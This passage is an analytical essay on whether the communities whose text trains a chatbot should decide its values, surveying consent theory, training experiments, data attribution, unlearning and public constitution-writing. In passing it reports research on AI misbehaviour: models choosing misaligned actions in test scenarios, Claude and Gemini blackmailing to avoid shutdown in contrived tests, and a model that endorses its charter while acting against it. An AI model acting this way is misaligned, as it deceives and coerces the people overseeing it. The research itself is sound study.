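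Refusing consent has similar limits. Viljoen imagines a public authority that records household water use to plan for droughts, and a resident, Cate, who objects. Withholding her data would barely protect her, because the authority can infer her habits from data about similar households. If many residents withheld theirs, the authority would plan less accurately, and the poorest and driest districts would suffer most. Cate's concern is how the authority treats households like hers, and she can't control that by giving or refusing consent. Viljoen therefore thinks the legitimacy of collecting data depends on democratic institutions that can weigh all the interests involved.

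Viljoen was writing mainly about systems that sort people, but a chatbot can give bad advice without classifying anyone. Her argument still applies, because the brother is complaining about what the chatbot tells his sister, and his complaint is equally strong whoever supplied the text. She gives a good reason to look beyond the contributors, but she leaves open which public should govern a given body of data, so she does not solve Goodin's problem of where to stop.

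### The case for contributors

Contributors can still argue that they are not just one interested party among thousands. Much of the material for their case is in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022), which came out of a collaboration on large language models among more than 1,000 people from 60 countries. The paper proposes values for governing language data, including credit for one's work, a share in the financial and social benefits, and a right for communities as well as individuals to control whether public resources include their language.

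The most obvious reason to give contributors a say in the model's values is their labour. Someone drove between villages with a tape recorder, and old people gave up their afternoons to talk. If the developer makes money from a chatbot that couldn't speak the language without them, they deserve some of it. But their labour is a better reason to pay them than to give them authority over the model's values, just as building a courthouse entitles builders to wages but not to decide the cases.

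Authorship is a more personal basis for a claim. The preacher's granddaughter could use it to object to a chatbot that sells insurance in his style. Money might not put that right, but her claim covers only his words and manner, not everything else the chatbot says.

The strongest reason to count people's agreement is that the chatbot may misrepresent them. If a judge from the capital asks it how families in the valley treat their daughters, the answer may shape how she rules. A false answer harms the people of the valley, and they are also the most likely to notice that it is false. They therefore have a good claim to a veto over what the chatbot presents as their custom. Their claim is weaker when the chatbot advises a stranger in the next valley without mentioning custom.

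These grounds also support the claims of different people. Labour supports the claims of those who made the recordings, authorship supports those of the speakers and their heirs, and misrepresentation affects every member of the community, including newborns who have contributed nothing. A developer that says it has the contributors' agreement should explain which of these groups it means.

The contributors have a much stronger case when the chatbot serves only the people whose speech it learned from. If nearly every household in the valley supplied recordings, uses the chatbot and lives with its advice, a council that represents the contributors also represents almost everyone else with a claim to be heard. The council could have real authority over the chatbot's values if people had given it that task. It would lose some of that authority as soon as the developer offered the same chatbot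 in the next valley.

### How a group can consent

A community's agreement has to consist of something its members or representatives do, because a community can't make up its mind as a person does. The simplest method is to ask every member, which respects each of them but also gives each a veto. If a community has 2,000 members and each would independently agree with a probability of 99.9%, the chance that all of them agree is 0.999^2000, or about 14%. The developer could instead use only the material of those who agree, but it would then have about 1,998 separate permissions and no decision by the community. That is a problem for things no individual owns, such as festival songs. The material of those who agree may also describe people who refused, as when a woman's cousin has written about her at length in letters.

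The second method relies on an institution that members already recognise, such as an elected council, a church synod, or a tribal or iwi (Māori tribal) authority. Its decision can count as the community's because members, including those on the losing side, accept the rules by which it decides. If the institution existed before the developer arrived, the developer also didn't design it to say yes. But its authority covers only certain subjects, and members who accept a council's decisions about roads and schools may not accept its decisions about what an AI model should tell them about their relatives.

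Speakers who are scattered across several cities may have no such institution. They could appoint delegates by election or by lot, with a written mandate and some means of removing them. Whether those delegates can agree on the speakers' behalf depends on who chooses them, which is why it matters whom the organisers of public-input studies recruited. If the developer picks twelve friendly speakers and calls them delegates, those twelve can agree only for themselves.

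Dissenters are easier to accommodate over data than over values. The council can license the festival songs, which belong to the community, while the developer leaves out the private letters of anyone who objects. A chatbot's default advice is harder to divide, since a member who dislikes it has no separate part to withdraw. Beltoft and colleagues propose recording such disagreements in the constitution by marking each provision as settled, contested, or deliberately left open. A contested provision would have a main text and one or more minority texts of equal standing, and would record who proposed each and why. The chatbot might then present both views on mediators and lawyers, or let a user choose.

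An issue counts as contested only if disagreement about it persists after informed deliberation, concerns values rather than facts, and belongs to a constituency rather than to individuals. The last condition is practical, since the document would otherwise need a clause for every eccentric view. It also means that the document leaves out the views of lone dissenters and of groups too frightened to identify themselves.

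Fear of that kind is one way in which an elite can capture a community's decision. Landowners might dominate the council, or the only members with time for meetings might be retired men. Control of the agenda can be enough. Suppose nine councillors rank the three rules about land as follows:

- three prefer the mediator, then the lawyer, then the other heirs;
- three prefer the lawyer, then the other heirs, then the mediator;
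- three prefer the other heirs, then the mediator, then the lawyer.

The mediator beats the lawyer by six votes to three, the lawyer beats the other heirs by six to three, and the other heirs beat the mediator by six to three. Even if everyone votes honestly, the chair can choose the result by setting the order of the votes. A chair who wants the lawyer to win can hold the vote between the other heirs and the mediator first, then put the winner against the lawyer. With a different order, either of the other two rules would win.

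Written dissents make capture easier to detect. If the young women of the valley are in the minority in version after version, anyone can see the pattern and ask why. Beltoft and colleagues also tested their process in a computer simulation and found that the constitution stayed stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held 75% of the seats on the deliberating body. This is encouraging about hostile crowds but less so about elites, who capture a council by taking its seats. Jernite and colleagues warn that the people who write the first standards tend to put the values that protect themselves ahead of those that others need more urgently.

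### Fair procedure instead of data origin

Identifying the right contributors may be the wrong first step. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that human data alone cannot settle which values a model should have. A developer that wants a model to learn values from people's behaviour must still decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out people who are clearly cruel or unreasonable. Even a perfect record of what people do and believe would not establish what a model ought to do, because people can be mistaken.

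Gabriel doesn't think finding the true moral theory would solve the problem either. Reasonable people would still disagree with it, and a developer that built it into a powerful system would be imposing its own beliefs on them. He therefore asks whether people who disagree about morality could find a fair way to choose principles for AI, and considers three possibilities.

One approach Gabriel considers is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people accept for different reasons. His leading candidate is human rights. The preacher and the lawyer might agree that nobody may threaten the brother, one because life is sacred and the other because the law forbids it. But as Gabriel says, the rights with the widest support are mostly prohibitions, and they give little guidance on choices like the one between mediator and lawyer. He also cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics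 guidelines that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy. The guidelines differed on what the principles meant, and companies had written the largest share of the documents.

The second possibility is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who didn't know whether she was the woman, the brother or the aunt might well want the chatbot to suggest talking to the other heirs first. She also wouldn't know whether she had contributed any recordings, so she would have no reason to give contributors extra weight simply for having contributed. She might still want to protect them from misrepresentation, in case she was one of them.

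Gabriel's third possibility is to combine people's actual views, by voting and discussion or by adding up their preferences. This approach is limited by the results of Kenneth Arrow and others, who proved that every rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one violates at least one mild condition of reasonableness. The council's circular votes are a small example of this problem. These methods also cannot determine who is entitled to take part.

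Gabriel seems right that fairness to those who must live with a model matters more than where its data came from. But identifying a fair principle does not give anyone the authority to impose it. An employee of the developer who correctly guessed what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance would have no more authority than a stranger. Gabriel also requires that people continue to endorse the principles after seeing them in practice, which means actual people must be asked.

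### Authorship by a political community

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) treats the citizens of a political community as the people whose agreement counts. He identifies two obstacles to the legitimacy of AI systems that exercise power. The opacity deficit is that nobody can fully follow how a modern model reaches a decision, so citizens can't judge its reasons. The political community deficit is that a model takes no part in the shared life and public argument through which a community comes to see its laws as its own. A judge, by contrast, belongs to the community she judges and has to answer to it for her reasoning.

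His example of the second deficit is Delphi, a research system that learned from 1.7 million moral judgements by people across the United States. Its answer to "Can I kill a tyrant?" changed from wrong to okay when "tyrant" was written with a capital T. Delphi is an old system, and current models are much less brittle. The example is still useful here because Delphi's verdict was not a judgement that any community had reached, even though so many people had contributed.

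In Abiri's view, a company's published constitution helps with opacity because people can read and debate the principles, even if they can't trace a particular answer back to them. It does little for the second deficit, since the company remains the author. He proposes that the public write the constitution instead, in an hourglass-shaped process that begins with a public education campaign, followed by wide consultation, drafting by a smaller body, and public ratification. "AI courts" would then decide example cases, which might include a quarrel like the siblings'. Developers would have to train every powerful model in the jurisdiction, whether run by a government or a company, on the constitution and the cases.

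Abiri answers the question of who should decide better than the fourth premise does, because his citizens include users, many of the people whom the outputs affect, and people who contributed nothing. But his answer is incomplete. The speakers of a small language rarely have their own jurisdiction. In a country of 20 million voters, 2,000 speakers would cast one in every 10,000 votes, and the national constitution might require their chatbot to send everyone to a lawyer. They would need the majority to grant them reserved powers, such as the veto over descriptions of their customs. If the brother has emigrated, he may have no vote at all. Abiri concedes that companies may not want to tailor models to each country, and that small or poor states may struggle to make such models.

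Much of his case also concerns belief. He calls an authority normatively legitimate when it fits the beliefs and values that justify its power, which is different from saying that it has a right to decide. Citizens who helped write a constitution may well accept it more readily. Whether they ought to accept it depends on other things, such as whether each of them had a fair chance to influence the result.

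### Who authorises the first procedure

Any such process has to be started by someone it did not choose. That person must decide who sits on the drafting body, how it votes and what counts as ratification, before any constitution exists to authorize those decisions. Beltoft and colleagues take this bootstrapping problem from the political theorist Jon Elster, whose *Constitutional Bootstrapping in Philadelphia and Paris* (1993) is named for two cases. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 had a mandate to revise the Articles of Confederation, which could be changed only if every state agreed. They wrote a new constitution instead and declared that the agreement of nine of the thirteen states would be enough. Two years later, representatives whom the king of France had summoned to Versailles for the Estates-General declared themselves a National Assembly and set about limiting his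 power. The assembly moved to Paris that autumn. Elster remarks elsewhere that constituent assemblies, once they exist, believe they are omnipotent.

A developer or ministry that convenes a public process for a chatbot is in the same position, usually with less of a mandate than the Philadelphia delegates had. The problem also applies to contributors, even though they came first, because whoever decided which villages to record was looking for good speakers of the dialect rather than choosing an electorate.

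Beltoft and colleagues reply that revision is part of what makes a constitution legitimate over time. A constitution can become legitimate despite its founders' lack of authority, because later participants can supply some of their own when they examine the document, change what they reject and keep the rest. Many Americans regard their constitution as binding without believing that the Philadelphia delegates were entitled to write it.

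The reply works only if people can change the rules, including those about who takes part. If the first council reserves every seat for contributors and only contributors can amend that rule, ten years of revision will not give users in the next valley a say. Silence is not enough, for the reason Hume gave about the passenger who wakes up at sea. People who leave a provision in place give it authority only if they knew about it and could have removed it without undue difficulty. Later approval also does not apply retroactively. If the siblings' generation eventually joins the council and votes to keep the rule about lawyers, the chatbot may be entitled to apply it from then on, but the brother who lost his field under the first version never had a say in that version.

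## Training experiments on how far data determine values

The argument's third premise is that the data determine the model's values. The developer could test this by training one chatbot with the community's recordings and another without them, giving both the same post-training, and asking each about the land. If both recommended a lawyer, the recordings would have made no difference to that advice. Researchers have run similar tests on other material. Pretraining text affects a model's values, but a fairly small number of later examples can override that effect.

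### Opinions before and after post-training

An early comparison came from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models, some with only pretraining and some with post-training as well, and compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with N answers in order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", their score is

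alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the average number of steps by which the model's answers would have to move to match the group's. Suppose a question has four answers, half the group chooses the first and half the second, and the model always chooses the first. Half of the model's answers would have to move one step, so W is 0.5 and the score is about 0.83.

The models with only pretraining came closest to moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's davinci, for example, scored 0.801 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 with those earning $100,000 or more, where a higher score means a closer match. For text-davinci-003, which had post-training, the scores were 0.692 and 0.708. It matched every income group worse than davinci did, but it matched the rich better than the poor. Among political groups, liberals replaced moderates as the closest match. The post-trained model also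 tended to put more than 99% of its probability on one answer even where people disagreed. Similarly, a chatbot may make the same recommendation every time although 30 raters in 100 preferred a different one.

The shift favored groups that resembled the raters OpenAI had described for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI had not published who rated its commercial models. The comparison was also not a controlled experiment, since OpenAI may have changed several things between the two models. A post-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, stayed close to its pretrained versions. All of these models are now long out of date.

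### Which stage sets the values a model expresses

*Value Drifts* reports a more controlled study. The researchers fine-tuned each of four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two sets of sample answers, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat consists of real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, while Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that a language model generated. The researchers then asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, took five answers to each, and had another model classify every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

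On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. These shifts match the leanings of the datasets. Among the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. So the same pretrained model ended up with different stances depending on which examples it was trained on afterwards.

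People assembled both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions about immigration. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. The people who contributed those conversations wrote the questions, but most of the values came from the older model's answers. If the council's developer fine-tuned its chatbot on WildChat, the chatbot might well become evasive about family quarrels, even though nobody in the valley or at the company wanted that.

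Training on preferences usually had much less effect, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. The researchers think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in popular datasets differ mainly in style. To test this, they wrote pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer for a value and one against it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, direct preference optimisation raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. An older method, which penalises differences from the starting model, left that support unchanged. The developer's choice of algorithm can therefore affect a model's values even when the raters' choices are the same.

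Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on sample answers) describes a similar result for much larger models. Researchers took the pretrained versions of two Gemini models, applied only the fine-tuning stage, and compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through all the later training. The two versions behaved much alike in ethical dilemmas, in refusing harmful requests and in cheating on programming tasks. The researchers limit this finding to Gemini. The comparison also does not show how much pretraining contributed, because every model had it.

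### What a model learns from text about AI

Isolating that contribution requires changing the pretraining text itself, which is expensive. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words) and varied only the content about AI. In one version they removed most discussion of AI. In two others they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs behaving either badly or well in difficult situations.

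The researchers then gave each model a choice between two actions in 4,174 scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers had generated some scenarios from articles and others from textbooks. The added documents covered only the situations from the articles. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

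| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then received identical post-training on more than two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of ranked answers, but the differences from pretraining largely persisted. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model given text about well-behaved AIs in pretraining chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on unaltered text.

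This is the best evidence for the third premise. People who wrote novels and blog posts about sinister computers apparently made the model somewhat more likely to act like one, and removing such text reduced the effect. But the largest change came from documents that the researchers generated with other language models. A developer that can cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% by adding documents that make up 1% of the text has much more control over the result than anyone who wrote the rest.

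The tests were limited to two-option questions, fairly small models and one training run for each version. They also concerned how an AI should behave, and the researchers could supply millions of documents expressing the same view on that subject. The valley's recordings are unlikely to be so consistent about inheritance.

Other work suggests that pretraining gives a model a range of characters, and post-training affects which of them users meet. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal patterns associated with character traits were already present after 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo 3, an open model. Post-training changed how the model expressed the traits but did not erase the patterns. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers included documents about a desired character from the start of pretraining. The model hardly differed from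 an ordinary one on a test of its values until post-training brought the character out.

### When later examples override earlier text

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when the two stages conflict. They invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of fair rules or by hiring the cheapest crew. They continued training the pretrained GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In new cases where the charter and the lowest price led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

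The researchers repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant chose profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A council that asked its chatbot whether it respected family custom could therefore get a reassuring answer even if the chatbot refers every dispute to court. The council would learn more by testing the chatbot on actual disputes.

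This seems to conflict with the results of Tice and colleagues, whose models kept most of the effect of pretraining. That is probably because little of their post-training concerned whether an AI should seek power or deceive its developers. Most of it covered general conversation, science and following instructions, and the much smaller share about safety dealt mainly with dangerous requests and offensive content. The earlier documents could still determine how the models handled questions of power and deception because few later examples, if any, contradicted them. Baines and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect for two charter rules that they left out of the fine-tuning examples. The model trained on the charter followed those rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents.

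In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic give a similar explanation for Claude 4's misbehavior in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They think its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so when the model had to act by itself, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

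The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3%. In the most efficient training set, a user rather than the AI faced the dilemma, and the AI only gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment.

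Claude wrote the advice itself, then rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. The editing mattered more than the users' dilemmas, and the constitution's writers set the standard for it. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents lasted through later training with rewards. Kutasov and colleagues ran these experiments mainly on two of Anthropic's smaller models and are unsure which features of the stories made them work.

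If training on advice to users can change how a model itself acts, the council could not protect its customs by checking only the examples about families. Examples about office politics or copyright might also change what the chatbot tells the woman about her brother.

Groups outside the large companies can write such material too. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associated AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, though the second model was trained on far less text. The advantage disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples unrelated to animals. Later fine-tuning could also erase the effect of documents that a community got into a model's training data,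 even if nobody at the developer opposed the community's values.

### Tracing a value to one community

These experiments changed large, known bodies of text. Measuring how much one community contributed to a finished model's values would require working backwards from the chatbot's answer to the letters and interviews behind it. The exact method is to remove one letter, train the model again and compare the answers, but nobody could afford to do that for every letter in an archive.

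Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training text z and an answer q, the estimate is

influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

Here g(z) is the gradient for the letter, which measures how the model's error on it would change with a small adjustment to each parameter, and g(q) is the gradient for the answer. If the two point the same way, training on the letter also made the answer more likely. H describes how steeply the error over all the training text rises around the finished model. Its inverse gives less weight to adjustments that would worsen the model's predictions of much other text. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which it rarely does. H is also so large for a language model that researchers have to approximate it.

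Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested such estimates by training small models with and without the sentences that contained a given feature, so they knew roughly where a model had learned it. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the feature. For facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, the figure was at most 35%. In the models trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects.

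Removing the supporting sentences from the training data also did little to remove the facts from the model. The model trained on all of Wikipedia got 20.5% of the Wikipedia-supported facts in the test right, and training without those sentences lowered this only to about 17%. A preference for lawyers over aunts is probably harder to trace than the name of a capital city, because it need not appear in any one sentence. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that poor estimates could lead to unfair payment or unwarranted blame.

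Redundancy causes a deeper problem. Suppose 10,000 letters recommend consulting an aunt, and any 1,000 of them would be enough to teach the chatbot to recommend it too. Removing one letter would change nothing, so even a perfect estimate would give each letter an influence of zero, although the letters together would be the whole reason for the advice. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, acknowledges that influence functions may miss this kind of redundancy. To check their estimates, the researchers had to train 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed.

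Something similar happens with behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes experiments on two odd traits of Gemini: a tendency to doubt that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini model on answers to 10,000 prompts. The model picked up both traits when a finished Gemini model had written the answers, but not when other companies' models had written them.

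They then looked at the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the other models' answers largely removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail when they replaced or deleted 540 prompts that involved role-play. Apparently the remaining examples were enough to teach the trait. If the valley's letters about city sons made the chatbot suspicious of the brother, deleting them might not help him much, but adding fairer answers about such sons might.

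Attribution may improve. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports close agreement between a newer method and models retrained from scratch, and the method can trace style as well as facts. The preacher's granddaughter might one day be able to show that the chatbot took its manner from his sermons. It would still be hard to divide credit for a value that thousands of people had expressed. Different methods can give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the one that suits their claim. If payments depended on the scores, both the developer and the council would have reason to look for a method that favored them.

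### What a community can withdraw

If the council withdraws its permission, the surest remedy is for the developer to retrain the model without the recordings. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, even though their models were far smaller than the leading ones. Retraining guarantees that the new model never learned from the recordings directly, but its advice may not change, since other text may have taught it the same thing.

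Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining. The developer adjusts the finished model so that it no longer reproduces the withdrawn material, usually while training it on other text to preserve its other abilities. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness.

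A model may also seem to have forgotten more than it has. According to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a model can pass the standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. For example, a chatbot might refuse to quote a withdrawn letter but recite it when asked for a bedtime story in the writer's voice. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found traces of supposedly forgotten material inside models, and models with more of these traces were easier to trick into revealing the material.

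The material may also survive outside the model, for instance in a collection of documents that the chatbot searches before it answers. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, conclude that current tests of models cannot show that material is gone from such stores, or that its influence will not return after later updates. This adds to the temporality problem that Pistilli and Trevelin describe. The traits that Gemini's answers passed on suggest that if the developer retrained its chatbot without the recordings but fine-tuned it on the old chatbot's answers, the new one could still inherit some of the old one's values.

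Most of this research tests whether a model has lost a piece of information. Such a loss matters a great deal to someone who wants a private letter removed, and withdrawal can at least keep the letter out of future versions. But a chatbot could lose the information from every letter in the archive and still give the same advice about land.

### Why being a cause is not the same as deciding

The people whose text a developer uses are together a cause of the model's values. Without their text, the chatbot would not have learned what an aunt or an inheritance is, and the experiments on text about AI show that what they wrote can affect how it behaves. A single small community usually has much less influence. Its recordings may be the source of most of what the chatbot learned about the dialect and local customs, but the chatbot will have learned about family quarrels from many other sources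 too. The community probably has the most influence on matters that the developer's later training doesn't cover.

The third premise is therefore false as stated. The contributors' data do not determine the model's values, since a developer can change those values a great deal without changing that data, by using different examples, a different algorithm or a different constitution. The data do influence the values, but this weaker premise would not support the conclusion, because people can influence a result without deciding it.

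The siblings' father is a cause of their quarrel, since he left the land to both of them, but he did not decide how it should end. To decide something, a person must have some idea of the alternatives and pick one. When the aunt gave her interviews in the 1990s, she chose what to tell the radio station. Suppose she complained in one interview that she had lost two friendships by mediating family quarrels, and the chatbot learned from this to recommend lawyers. She would be a cause of that advice, but it might appall her. The same would be true if the chatbot had learned only from her interviews, so better evidence that data shape values would not repair the argument.

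Contributors can decide some of a model's values if they write or choose training examples knowing what the examples are for. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, 164 examples were enough to reverse a model's priorities. The council would probably gain more control over the chatbot's advice by writing two hundred sample answers about inherited land than by licensing another thousand hours of recordings, provided the developer allowed this and didn't override the answers with later training.

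## Experiments that let the public write a model's principles

People can deliberately shape a model's values by writing sample answers, or by writing the principles that the developer trains the model to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried letting members of the public contribute to these principles, and researchers in Denmark have proposed a permanent arrangement. Unlike the aunt when she gave her radio interviews, the participants knew they were commenting on how a model should behave. But the companies did not look for people whose text had gone into their models, and neither company let participants make the final decision.

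### How 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the best-known of these experiments, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024). They worked with a survey company to recruit 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company's tools did not cover. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and had discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter had attracted spam. The sample therefore represented Americans who already had some interest in the subject.

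Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool for collecting the opinions of large groups. Each person saw short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by the constitution Anthropic was then using for Claude. In the instructions, they told participants that the results would be used to train a chatbot and that voters would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab".

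People submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275 statements. Some of these decisions took judgement, such as dropping "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no means of reporting anything. Many models now work as agents that can send messages, so whether they should report illegal activity is now a practical question.

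Next, software placed the participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they had voted, and a clustering procedure divided them into two opinion groups. About 65% of the people were in the larger one. For each statement s, the researchers calculated its group-aware consensus (GAC), which with two groups is

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s).

The score is the estimated probability that a random member of group A agrees with the statement, multiplied by the same estimate for group B. Each additional group would add another factor. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the statement would fall just below the 0.723 cut-off and be left out of the constitution. With 91% and 80%, the score would be 0.728 and the statement would be included.

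The researchers chose the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's constitution, not because they had a view about how much agreement is enough. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They thought training was more likely to work well with a document of similar length. This put the cut-off at 0.723, above the median score of 0.70, and left out more than half of the statements that had survived moderation. If Anthropic's constitution had been half as long, a public statement would have needed a higher score to be included.

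Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles.

### What the public's principles changed

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. Only the constitution differed, since both models had the same pretraining data, human ratings for helpfulness, settings and random seed. This is a real version of the deferential and challenging chatbots, because whatever permission the people who wrote the pretraining text had given covered both models equally.

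The two constitutions shared roughly half of their ideas. The public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Anthropic's had a principle that the model should avoid giving specific legal advice and suggest asking a lawyer. The public's had no such principle, which would matter to the woman with her father's land. It favoured responses that respect human autonomy and responses that help communities flourish together. Those two principles might conflict in her case, and the researchers left it to the model to balance them.

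On standard tests the models were hard to tell apart:

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 | 22 |

The Elo scores here summarise how often raters preferred one model's answer to the other's in side-by-side comparisons. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the answer from the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The gap only just reached statistical significance. The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", but the discussion calls it harmlessness and treats a higher score as better, so the public's model probably did slightly worse.

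The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when the accompanying text does not give enough information to answer a question. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, perhaps because of the principle on accessibility.

More surprisingly, the model trained on the public's principles matched Americans' opinions slightly worse than the other model on the poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used to compare models with groups of Americans. The gap was two or three percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, as one might expect after the public had asked for impartiality. People's opinions on immigration are evidently a poor guide to what they want a chatbot to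 say about it. The same could be true in the valley, where a chatbot that picked up the older generation's views on inheritance from the recordings might repeat opinions that the speakers would not have wanted it to bring into other people's quarrels.

General principles can also have effects that nobody voted for. One of the 75 principles is to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while the other model began a story about a girl alone in a house at night. The people who voted for that principle were probably thinking of menacing chatbots, not ghost stories. They voted without seeing examples of a model's behaviour, which the researchers regard as something to improve. Participants also never endorsed the finished model, because the experiment had no stage at which they tried it and said whether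 it was what they had meant.

### Whether the process is majority rule

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, objects that the process is "a kind of rule by the majority", because principles that most participants chose would govern the model even when it talks to people who reject them. He points out that the two opinion groups disagreed strongly about whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and whether it should put the common good before individual preferences. He acknowledges that majorities also prevail in ordinary democracies, but says that people use chatbots in private. He wonders whether they should be able to set the values of their own assistants instead of having public morality imposed on these conversations.

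Group-aware consensus was meant to prevent this, and it partly succeeds. Neither of Caputo's two examples became a principle. With two groups, a statement's score cannot exceed the lower of the two groups' rates of agreement, so every statement in the constitution needed the support of at least 72.3% of each group. If everyone in the larger group but only 40% of the smaller group agreed with a statement, about 79% of all participants would support it. That would win almost any ordinary vote, but the statement would score 0.40 and fail.

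However, the formula only protects groups that the clustering procedure finds. Suppose a religious minority had 20 participants, all among the 386 people in the smaller group. If they rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, agreement in their group would still be about 95%, and the statement would pass easily. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in each of two groups scores 0.81 and is included. If the software had sorted the same people's votes into four groups, each with 90% support, the statement would score 0.66 and be excluded.

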